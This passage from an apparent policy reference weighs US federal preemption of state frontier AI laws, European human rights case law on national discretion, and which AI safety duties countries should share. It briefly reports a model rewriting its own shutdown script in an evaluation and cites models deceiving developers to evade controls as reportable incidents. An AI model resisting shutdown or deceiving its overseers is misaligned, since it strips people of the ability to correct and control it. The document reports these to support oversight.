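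An executive order can't repeal a state law, and *Ross* makes it harder to win the argument that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. California and New York went ahead with their frontier laws.

The attempt then moved to Congress, where two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models.

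Even this limited override was hard to interpret. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said it would affect a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. The Washington Examiner reported that the states' frontier laws would survive (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026), but the law firm DLA Piper thought the wording could override all three frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If the draft had passed, courts might have needed years to settle the question, and the override would have lasted only three years.

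Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the override. Obernolte and Trahan's next version, the FRONTIER Act of July, still included an override, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

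By December the leading proposals no longer overrode stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find this in all three bills they compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act), and call it "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| Proposal | Who would check the models | Main power or duty | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
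| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; government can block release | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Remain |

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two have no formal Republican backers. Maloy wants the bill to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, and Democrat Sara Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

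### The case for a ceiling

A ceiling spares companies from following fifty state laws. The sponsors of the July bill wanted uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This argument is strong for start-ups but weaker for frontier developers, because they are few and rich and the state laws passed so far have much in common. The burden could grow, however, if dozens of states passed laws with different tests.

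A strict state law can also affect people who never voted for it. Suppose one state with a tenth of the country's population requires a six-month wait before release, and a developer delays its model everywhere to keep a single launch date. Nine-tenths of the people who wait had no say in the law. They benefit too if the wait prevents a serious attack, but if it achieves little, they go without a useful product for six months because of another state's mistake.

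The federal government also knows more about some of the dangers. It has intelligence agencies and its own testing centre, CAISI, while a state attorney general may have no one who can judge whether a model helps people make a nerve agent. This is a good reason for federal testing, but states could use the federal results without giving up their own laws.

The best argument for a ceiling may be political. Companies and their allies in Congress might accept strict federal duties in exchange for an end to state ones. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed by then. When Trahan dropped the override from the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte did not formally join the new bill, though the two are still talking. If a floor can't pass and a strict ceiling can, the ceiling could be safer than no federal law.

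### The case for a floor

Bullock nonetheless concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good as written, because its override was so broad. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner article said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

A single federal definition can remove protection even where it looks stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, counted some critical safety incidents even if they caused no harm. But the draft left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include. Companies would have to report both kinds of incident under a federal minimum, but a single federal rule overriding state laws would let them stop reporting the deception cases, which may be the earliest warning of a loss of control.

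Timing is another problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so if Congress added an immediate override of state law, most state duties would end a year and a half before their replacements began. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, similarly asked Congress to keep state laws in force under the July bill until the federal ones were ready. Any law with a ceiling should include this condition, because its only disadvantage for developers is a longer wait for uniformity.

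A floor also limits the damage if the federal rule is too weak. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. As a floor, it would add federal powers to the duties in California, New York and Illinois, but as a ceiling it could cancel Illinois's audit requirement just as that requirement takes effect. Congress can correct a weak ceiling only by passing another law, which may take years.

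The case for a minimum is therefore stronger for safety duties. Frontier developers can afford to comply with stricter rules in a few states, while a ceiling set too low would leave the whole country exposed. A single rule makes more sense for details that add cost without adding safety, such as the form companies use to report incidents.

American car emissions law offers a compromise by allowing two standards. The Clean Air Act generally forbids states to set their own standards for new cars, but California can ask for a waiver to set stricter ones, which other states can then copy. Congress could give one or two states the same role in frontier AI. California's waivers depend on federal consent, however, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of them, including the one for the state's plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars.

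## How national discretion has narrowed and widened over time

The European Court of Human Rights usually narrows national discretion over several cases, and it has sometimes restored part of it. It rarely acts as abruptly as the US federal government did when it cancelled California's waivers. Its rulings on legal gender recognition and on same-sex couples are the clearest examples of gradual narrowing.

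### Legal gender recognition, 1986 to 2002

Mark Rees, a British transgender man, wanted the authorities to change the sex on his birth certificate. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain could refuse. Member states differed on whether to allow such changes, so Britain had wide discretion. But the judges said the law seemed to be in a "transitional stage", and told Britain to keep the need for reform under review as science and society changed.

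Caroline Cossey, a transgender woman, applied in February 1984 and received her judgment in September 1990. The European Court of Human Rights still saw little common ground among member states and no significant new science. It ruled for Britain again, this time by only two votes, and repeated its advice to review the law. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (1990), Judges Palm, Foighel and Pekkanen, three of the dissenters, stressed the earlier warning and called it "unusual but important and relevant".

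The vote was just as close in the European Court of Human Rights' *Sheffield and Horsham v. the United Kingdom* (1998). By then Liberty, a British civil liberties group, had surveyed 37 countries and found that all but four allowed some change to the birth certificate. The court replied that countries had no common approach to the effects of recognition in areas such as marriage, parenthood and data protection. It also criticised Britain for apparently taking no steps to review its law since the *Rees* case.

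Four years later Britain lost a case brought by Christine Goodwin. She had undergone gender reassignment surgery through the National Health Service and lived as a woman, but the law still treated her as a man. She could not marry a man, and had to wait until 65 for the state pension that other women received at 60. The European Court of Human Rights found it illogical for a state to provide the treatment and then refuse to recognise the result.

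The Court accepted that countries still differed over the consequences of recognition, but called this "hardly surprising" among 43 countries. It gave more weight to the international trend towards recognition, including in Australia and New Zealand. Scientific doubts about what causes people to be transgender had helped Britain in 1998. They were still unresolved in 2002, but the Court now thought they mattered less, because most countries' health services accepted the condition and treated it.

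The main change was that the judges looked for agreement on the details in 1998 but accepted agreement on the principle in 2002. Britain could no longer refuse to recognise a transgender person's new gender, but it could choose how to do so. The Court also found a breach of the right to marry, although only 54% of member states clearly allowed transgender people to marry in their new gender, according to Liberty's latest survey. A country could set conditions for such marriages but could not rule them out. Britain passed its Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

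For AI safety rules, *Goodwin* supports looking first for agreement on the principle, since countries will nearly always differ on some detail.

### Same-sex couples, 2010 to 2023

Horst Schalk and Johann Kopf asked the authorities in Vienna for permission to marry in 2002 and were refused. Austria introduced registered partnerships in January 2010, a few months before the Court decided their case. The Court accepted for the first time that a same-sex couple could have a "family life" under the Convention. It also saw an emerging consensus on giving same-sex couples legal recognition, but only 19 of the 47 member states did so. Austria therefore had a margin over when to reform its law, and the Court did not fault it for not acting sooner.

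By July 2015, when the European Court of Human Rights decided *Oliari and Others v. Italy*, 24 of the 47 Council of Europe states legally recognised same-sex couples. The Court ruled that Italy had breached the Convention by giving these couples no adequate legal status. Besides the number of states, it relied on the Italian Constitutional Court's repeated calls for parliament to legislate and on surveys suggesting that most Italians supported recognition. Three of the seven judges would have based the ruling only on these Italian circumstances. Italy's parliament created civil unions in May 2016.

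*Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (January 2023) turned this into a duty for every member state. Thirty states already recognised same-sex couples in some way, and the Court held that the others must do so too. States keep more discretion over the form of recognition, so they can offer civil partnership instead of marriage. Russia had argued that most Russians disapproved of same-sex relationships, but the Court refused to make a minority's rights depend on the majority's approval. Later that year, it made similar findings against Romania, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland. Russia had already left the Council of Europe and did not comply.

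| Case | Countries' laws, as the Court saw them | Outcome | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rees* (1986) | Divided | No breach; keep the law under review | 12–3 |
| *Cossey* (1990) | Little common ground | No breach; same advice | 10–8 |
| *Sheffield and Horsham* (1998) | No common approach to the consequences | No breach; criticism of Britain | 11–9 |
| *Goodwin* (2002) | Continuing trend towards recognition | Duty to recognise; state chooses the means | Unanimous |
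| *Schalk and Kopf* (2010) | 19 of 47 recognise couples | No breach; state chooses the timing | 4–3 |
| *Oliari* (2015) | 24 of 47 | Breach, partly for Italian reasons | Unanimous |
| *Fedotova* (2023) | 30 states | Duty for all members; state chooses the form | 14–3 |

In both lines of cases, the Court first left states a choice but signalled that it would revisit the question. It imposed a duty only after more countries had changed their laws, and the duty covered only the principle. No fixed number of countries triggers such a duty. In 1998, 33 of the 37 countries in Liberty's survey were not enough, but in 2015 a bare majority of member states was. So a government can't tell from the count alone when its discretion will end.

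The warnings did little to change British law. After three warnings in twelve years, an official working group set out options for reform in April 2000, but the government did nothing effective to pursue them. The warnings still made the final ruling easier to justify, because Britain could not say it came as a surprise.

### Abortion and prisoners' votes

Agreement among states does not always narrow the margin. *A, B and C v. Ireland* (December 2010) was brought by three women who had travelled from Ireland to Britain for abortions because Irish law allowed abortion only to save the mother's life. The vast majority of member states had more liberal laws. The Court still left Ireland a broad margin, citing the profound moral views of the Irish people about the life of the unborn.

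Six of the seventeen judges objected that the Court had never before disregarded a European consensus for such a reason. According to Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas, in *The Failure to Destroy the Authority of the European Court*, the majority used the margin to avoid the most controversial issues. Irish voters removed the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum.

Ireland did lose on one point, because it had no effective procedure for a woman to find out whether her life was in enough danger for a lawful abortion. The Court required it to provide one. Similarly, a court that did not want to decide whether an AI model was too dangerous to release might still require the government to have a proper procedure for deciding.

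The Court narrowed national discretion over prisoners' voting rights and then partly restored it. In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), it ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners. In April 2010, a smaller panel went further in *Frodl v. Austria*, saying that a judge should decide on the loss of the vote in each case. British politicians resisted, and in February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban.

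In *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 3)* (May 2012), the Court confirmed *Hirst* but dropped the requirement for a judge's decision. It upheld an Italian law that took the vote mainly from people sentenced to three years or more. Those sentenced to at least five lost it permanently, though they could apply to regain it after serving their sentence. The Italian law distinguished serious crimes from minor ones, which gave the Court a legal reason to treat Italy differently from Britain. But political pressure may also have played a part, because Britain had intervened in the case and the judgment came a month after governments met in Brighton to discuss the Court's powers.

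Britain never repealed its ban on prisoners voting. In 2017 it offered a small administrative change that would let about 100 prisoners on temporary release vote at any one time. The Council of Europe's member governments accepted this and closed the case in 2018, thirteen years after the judgment. A country that resists for long enough may therefore keep most of a rule the Court has rejected.

### From Brighton to Chișinău

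Member governments held conferences on the Court's future between 2010 and 2018. Britain hosted the one in Brighton in April 2012, and Denmark hosted the last, in Copenhagen. Both governments wanted the Court to defer more to national authorities. *Legal Change in Times of Backlash* notes that the declarations from these two meetings went further than the others in prescribing how the Court should operate.

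The Brighton Declaration was much milder than Britain's draft. It encouraged the Court to give great prominence to subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation, and to apply them consistently, but also confirmed the Court's authority to interpret the Convention. The meeting led to Protocol 15, which amended the Convention's preamble in August 2021 to include both principles. The preamble now says that states "enjoy a margin of appreciation, subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the Court. The protocol's explanatory report says the amendment was meant to match the Court's existing doctrine, so on paper it gave states almost nothing new.

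The latest push concerns migration. All 46 member states adopted the Chișinău Declaration in Moldova on 15 May 2026, five months after governments had split over the issue. As Thym (2026) explains in *The Chișinău Declaration*, the text collects statements from the Court's judgments that favour border control, without directly challenging earlier rulings. It also invites states to develop domestic frameworks for applying the Convention. Thym thinks this invitation is probably a plea for parliaments to set general rules on matters such as deportation, where courts have often weighed each person's circumstances.

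The Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" that judges should interpret in light of present-day conditions, and it has usually done so to extend protection, as in *Goodwin*. In the Chișinău declaration, governments instead cited present-day conditions as a reason to limit migrants' rights, for instance when Belarus or Russia steers people towards a border to put pressure on a neighbour. Thym expected three pending cases about this practice to be the first test of the declaration. The Court still has the final say on what the declaration means for its rulings.

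An AI treaty would face similar pressure. If an independent body could tighten the common minimum as models became more dangerous, governments would also ask it to loosen the minimum when they feared falling behind a rival. The treaty's drafters would have to decide in advance what evidence could justify a change in either direction.

### What the statistics can and can't tell

Researchers disagree about whether this pressure has changed the Court's rulings. *Rebalancing European Human Rights* (Madsen 2018) found that the Court used the terms "margin of appreciation" and "wide(r) margin" more often after Brighton, especially in cases about private life and access to the Court. Madsen concluded that the Court was leaving more to states. The rise looks less striking over a longer period, because the Court used the term most often, relative to its number of cases, in the 1980s and 1990s, and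 counting words doesn't show which side won.

The results of 21,954 judgments from 1960 to 2019 are more informative. In judgments that mentioned the margin, 56% of decisions found a violation of the Convention, compared with 80% in judgments that did not, so states won more than twice as often when the margin came up. Yet mention of the margin explained only about 4% of the variation in results.

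These figures are consistent because only about 9% of the decisions came from judgments that mentioned the margin. Even a large difference in those cases can explain little of the variation across all the decisions, so the 4% figure doesn't prove that the margin is unimportant.

A better reason for doubt is that judges discuss the margin mostly in difficult cases, which states win more often anyway. The Court rejects most hopeless applications before judgment and can decide obvious violations by applying settled law. The cases in between are more evenly balanced. Measures of difficulty, such as a case's official importance rating, predicted states' wins better than a mention of the margin did.

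Some mentions also have little to do with the result. In 22 of the 202 important judgments from 2012 to 2019 that contain the term, it appears only in the parties' arguments or in judges' separate opinions. In another 14, the Court mentioned it without using it to decide the case. Published judgments also cover only a small share of applications, since the Court turns away more than 90% of them. If the Court had become more deferential, it might be rejecting more complaints at the start, where outsiders can't see its reasons.

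Other researchers have looked for effects on particular countries or rights. In *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, Stiansen and Voeten (2020) found that the Court issued fewer violation judgments against established democracies that had criticised it. In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?*, Helfer and Voeten (2022) studied separate opinions in which judges accused the majority of quietly retreating from earlier protections. Helfer and Voeten treated these accusations as suggestive evidence of a real retreat because the judges knew the cases well.

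Stone Sweet and colleagues disagree. They reread 23 of the judgments in that study, choosing those most likely to support its argument, and found a retreat in only one, *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), in which the Court upheld a ban on covering the face in public. One of the three researchers thought that even in that case the Court had not removed any protection it had previously recognised. In some of the other cases, the Court had declined to expand rights.

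Both sides may be partly right, because a court under pressure can stop extending rights without reversing its earlier rulings. An analysis published by Columbia SIPA, a school of international affairs, finds that the Court stepped back from progressive rulings on refugees and asylum seekers after the conferences. Twenty-three judgments also can't show what happened in thousands of others. On this evidence, political pressure seems to slow the narrowing of national discretion more often than reverse it.

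A ruling can also change the law in countries that were not parties to the case. Helfer and Voeten (2014), in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change*, matched the Court's rulings on LGBT rights with the laws of every member state. To account for the general trend, they also tracked policies on which the Court had not ruled. They found that a judgment against one country substantially raised the chance that others would change their laws.

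According to Voeten's summary in The Monkey Cage, *The imperfect but real effects of international institutions on LGBT rights* (2013), the effect appeared only where public support for homosexuality was low and the government did not rely mainly on rural, religious or nationalist voters. Countries with more tolerant voters and urban, secular governments changed their laws without the Court's help. Governments that relied on rural, religious or nationalist voters tended to resist whatever the Court ruled.

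### Why litigation is likely to be too late

Almost sixteen years passed between *Rees* and *Goodwin*, and more than twelve between *Schalk and Kopf* and *Fedotova*. By contrast, open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within four to seven months. Even one case can take too long. Cossey waited six and a half years for a judgment. If a case about a closed AI model took that long, anyone could have downloaded a model that hacks equally well before the court ruled.

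The Court can move faster. In the Swiss climate case, it narrowed states' discretion in a single judgment, though it had an agreed treaty to rely on and still took more than three years. It can also, within days, order a state not to take a particular step while a case is pending, which it does mostly to stop deportations. Someone might ask for such an order before a government approved a dangerous model, but would normally have to show an imminent risk of irreparable harm.

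Agreement among European laws may come faster for AI than it did in these cases. The EU AI Act set the same duties for frontier models in 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members (59%) at once. By comparison, 24 of 47 members (51%) recognised same-sex couples at the time of *Oliari*. A court might give one joint law less weight than 27 separate national decisions, but it might not have to wait decades for a consensus. The length of each case would still be a problem.

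A European ruling would also probably not influence the United States and China the way past rulings have influenced member states. Helfer and Voeten (2014) found especially large effects where national courts could use the Court's precedents to strike down domestic laws, which American and Chinese courts can't do.

Gradual narrowing works better for AI rules whose failures a country can correct later. If employers use a biased hiring tool, judges can compare national laws as they develop and eventually require better protection. Applicants suffer in the meantime, but the country can still stop the harm by changing the rule. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a later ruling can only prevent further releases, because the published weights can't be recalled.

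An AI treaty could follow the Court's sequence of warning, review and duty on a much shorter timetable. Countries might at first choose whether to require a safeguard, but agree to review that choice every six months. The safeguard would become compulsory once independent tests showed that open-weight models were close to an agreed danger level, even if most countries had not yet adopted it. If later tests showed the safeguard did not work, countries could use the same review to drop it.

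## Sorting AI safety obligations by how much variation they tolerate

Even if countries agree to review their AI safety rules every six months, they first have to decide which duties to share. The economics of cross-border harm and the court rulings suggest five questions to ask about any duty:

1. Does the harm from a weak rule fall abroad?
2. Is the harm reversible?
3. Can firms or models escape the rule easily?
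4. Do states agree on the aim?
5. Are national authorities better placed to judge?

### From answers to verdicts

How much an obligation should vary between countries depends most on where the harm from a weak rule falls. If nearly all of it falls within the country that made the rule, the people harmed can vote for a better one, so each country should choose for itself. If much of it falls abroad, countries need at least a common aim.

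Countries may need a common measure as well as a common aim. A measure is a specific requirement, such as a test or a level of security. The case for a common one is strong if the harm is irreversible, the rule is easy to escape, and applying it takes no knowledge of a particular society. Some measures, such as definitions, also work properly only if every country uses the same ones. Otherwise, countries can pursue the common aim in their own ways.

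A common rule may still be necessary when governments disagree about its aim, though the disagreement makes it harder to get. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU none obliged a developer to evaluate its models. Governments seem to agree on the aims much more than they have committed to meeting them. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps at home before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

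*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar question for nine areas of AI policy, considering cross-border effects, regulatory arbitrage, differences in governments' capacity, and whether national rules work together. It finds strong benefits from international governance of model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias. The five questions add irreversibility and agreement on the aim, which matter a great deal once a developer can publish a dangerous model.

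Incompatible rules also cost companies money. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common technical standards, notes that one AI system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its developer has to repeat assessments. This cost is a good reason for common forms and definitions, but a weaker reason for a common level of safety, because it falls on companies rather than on people endangered by weak rules.

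### The verdicts

The verdicts in this table are this reference's own reasoning, not the findings of a court or a study.

| Duty | Harm abroad? | Reversible? | Easy to escape? | Agreed aim? | National authorities better placed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Yes | Often not | Yes | Mostly | No | Common aim and common measure |
| Publication of weights above a threshold | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Common aim and common measure |
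| Security of weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Common aim and common measure |
| Tests before release | Yes | Not for published weights | Partly | Yes | No | Common aim and common measure; each country picks the testers |
| Incident reports | Yes | Often | Partly | Yes | For the response, not the definitions | Common aim and common measure, for definitions only |
| Approval before release | Yes | Not for published weights | Partly | Yes, but not on the method | Partly | Common aim and national means |
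| Limits on internal use for AI research | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Common aim and national means |
| Safety frameworks | Indirectly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Common aim and national means |
| Outside audits | Indirectly | Yes | Partly | Yes, but not on the method | Partly | Common aim and national means |
| Whistleblower protection | Indirectly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Common aim and national means |
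| Liability and penalties | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Common aim and national means |
| Regulator design | Indirectly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Common aim and national means |
| Rules on schools and work | Little | Mostly | Often | No | Yes | National choice |
| Rules on elections | Some | Not after the vote | Often | Partly | Yes | National choice |

Thresholds come first because they determine when the other duties apply. A country that sets its danger threshold too high weakens its rules on testing, security and publication, even if those rules are strictly worded.

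It is difficult to choose a level of weight security that developers can reach. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Some developers had committed to protecting their weights from criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. Research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and securing hardware supply chains would probably take years. A common minimum could therefore start with protection against criminals and insiders and rise on a fixed schedule. Governments would have to help, because developers lack access to classified intelligence about who is trying to break in.

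States have barely begun to discuss limits on using models for AI research, but some companies have started to. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's new risk policy counts models autonomously creating or improving other AI systems as a form of loss of control. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested considering a speed limit on AI self-improvement. A common aim could be that no developer lets AI direct this research unless people can follow and stop it. Nobody yet knows which limit works best, so it would be premature to impose one everywhere.

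A safety framework is a plan, and countries can use different rules to get a useful one from a developer. Whistleblower protection can also vary. California makes developers tell staff about their rights, for example by putting up notices at work, while the EU relies mainly on a directive that covers many industries. Under either approach, warnings can reach an authority. A single rule would have to fit different systems of employment law and would improve safety little.

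Liability also depends on national courts, but countries need some common aim because victims may live abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the law on compensation for cross-border AI harm as underdeveloped. Countries could at least let foreign victims sue on the same terms as their own residents, while keeping their own rules on fault and damages.

Countries can also choose whether to put their regulator in a ministry or make it an independent agency, but it must have the power to act on what it finds. In the places Schwab and colleagues studied, four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. This need not be a problem if an existing body hires people who understand frontier models. A more serious weakness is that almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

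Election rules are harder to classify. A country's limits on AI-generated campaign advertisements mostly affect its own voters and have to fit its own campaign laws. But a country can also let people on its territory run an influence campaign against another country. Countries should be free to set rules for their own elections, but not to permit interference in other countries' elections.

### Publishing weights above a danger level

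Publishing the weights of models above an agreed danger level is the strongest candidate for a uniform rule, because the harm can reach every country and nobody can recall the model. Hosting sites can delete copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual users, but determined attackers can find a copy elsewhere.

Letting each country choose its own method wouldn't be enough. If China required approval and the United States relied on liability, an American developer willing to risk a lawsuit could still publish the model. The same rule therefore has to bind every country whose developers can publish such a model.

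The rule also wouldn't have to ban open weights. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Under a common measure, a developer would test each leading model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker could use it, and could publish the weights only if the model stayed below the danger level in that test.

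DeepSeek adopted a similar approach in a policy summary of 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that approving a model for DeepSeek's own online service no longer means approving it for publication. The company compares each model with rival models separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes three tiers.

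| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the relevant safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra analysis against risk limits, strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of an ample margin below the risk limits |

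Before publishing a model, DeepSeek also tests it without the filters that protect its online service. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The higher rate is the relevant one for a model that anyone can download, because users can run it without those guardrails.

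One weakness of the tiers as a common measure is that they depend partly on what other developers have already published. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable. As an invented example, suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with today's open-weight models, and each new release adds 3 percentage points. After four releases, the success rate is 17%. A fixed limit of 15% would block the fourth release, but a rule that limited only the increase from each release might allow all four.

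DeepSeek's risk limits may prevent this in its two upper tiers, but the company itself decides whether the margin is ample. Its committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams and invites outside experts only when necessary. 刘 warns that companies may not keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. An international rule would need an agreed limit and a reviewer outside the company.

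Agreement among states is the weakest part of the case. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in July for both open source and security and control, and thinks China has not decided how to balance them. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the US government exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because mistakes with open weights are the hardest to correct.

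In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) instead proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. This would give hospitals and businesses a better alternative to Chinese models. It would do much less to prevent misuse, since attackers could still choose the most dangerous model available.

American constitutional law may also limit a common rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should protect free speech in case they are. In a comparable case in 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and required prompt review by a court. Countries could agree on the danger level and each set their own appeals procedure.

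### Incident reports

Countries need a common definition of an incident to detect patterns that don't show up in any one country's records. Suppose experts would recommend action after ten failures of the same kind, and four countries have each recorded three. A common definition would let the countries combine their records and count all twelve, whereas with different definitions each may treat its three as unimportant.

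Current definitions of a safety incident differ on whether someone must already have been harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes California's law, which counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's final law uses the same definition. The EU's Code of Practice covers any serious cybersecurity breach, presumably including weight theft.

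If someone stole a model in California, its developer might therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days but not to California until someone was hurt. By then the thief could have had the model for months. The developer might also never learn of the injury, because the thief would be running the model on other computers.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that some events call for an international response before anyone confirms harm. These events are a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They found only one trigger in California's law that applies before harm occurs, which covers a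 model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

The paper tested its proposal on ten incidents. The proposal recommended international coordination for five, an alert for two and no international response for three. One of the three was an alleged plot to use ricin, a deadly poison. Even a carefully written definition can therefore miss a case that many governments would want to hear about, so countries should expect to revise the first version.

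Experience in other industries suggests that the definitions have to come early. Under the Basel II international banking rules, banks could monitor losses against a set tolerance only once they had agreed on categories and reported consistently. EU law also makes financial firms group computer failures with the same root cause, so a series of small ones can count as a major incident. AI regulators could group related incidents across borders in the same way, but only with comparable records.

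None of this requires a single world regulator. In aviation, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, under rules that nearly all countries share. A national authority can call its own emergency services, question witnesses in their own language and protect trade secrets under its own law. Governments would also hesitate to send a foreign body the details of a flaw in their defences, but they could still share the kind of event, the model involved and the likely cause.

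There is still time to agree on definitions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California required AI-specific incident reports. New York will join them in January. Countries that have not yet legislated can easily adopt a common definition, but those with existing laws would have to amend them.

### Approval before release

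The case for uniformity is much weaker for rules that require government approval before a model is released. These rules aim to keep dangerous models from the public until they have adequate safeguards. Many countries share this aim, but audits or liability might achieve it without a government licence.

Voluntary restraint alone is unreliable. CSIS points out that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public was consistent with the pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024, but no authority could have required the company to do so. A different company might have released the model. An earlier version of New York's law would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but legislators removed that provision.

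*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further than approval before release and suggests that national rules may at some point require approval before a large training run starts. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would develop common standards and inspect for compliance. Such a system could prevent accidents during training as well as misuse after release, but it would give officials control over research whose results nobody yet knows.

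A government's power to stop a model also affects people abroad. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. A company in Japan that relied on one of them had no say in that decision. If forty countries each had to approve a model before any of them could use it, they would all have to wait for the slowest one.

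An example with invented figures helps distinguish approval from the tests it relies on. Suppose developers want to release 100 dangerous models and tests detect 80 of them.

| System | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|
| A regulator must approve each release and refuses models that fail | 80 |
| Auditors report the results, but developers release a quarter of the failed models anyway | 60 |
| Auditors report the results, and the law forbids the release of a failed model | 80 |

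Audits can therefore protect people as well as approval does, as long as a failed test has a binding consequence. Neither system stops the 20 models that pass by mistake, so countries need better tests and continued monitoring after release to catch them. A regulator may still be harder to mislead than an auditor paid by the developer, so a country that chooses audits has to keep auditors independent.

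Liability alone does not meet this condition, so a country that preferred to rely on it would also have to ban the release of models that fail.

Countries also differ in what they can do well. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) points out that the resources needed to carry out a duty vary from country to country. A government with its own computing power can support independent testing directly. A regulator without qualified testers would have to approve models it didn't understand or block models that might be safe. A small country could instead accept results from a testing institute it trusted.

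As a common minimum, no model that fails the agreed tests should reach the public without further safeguards. Each country could choose whether a regulator, a licensed auditor or another qualified body decides if a model has passed. Countries have less room for this choice when a developer wants to publish a model's weights.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. According to Education Week, New York's covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. The two cities can safely choose different rules because nearly all the benefits and harms fall on their own pupils.

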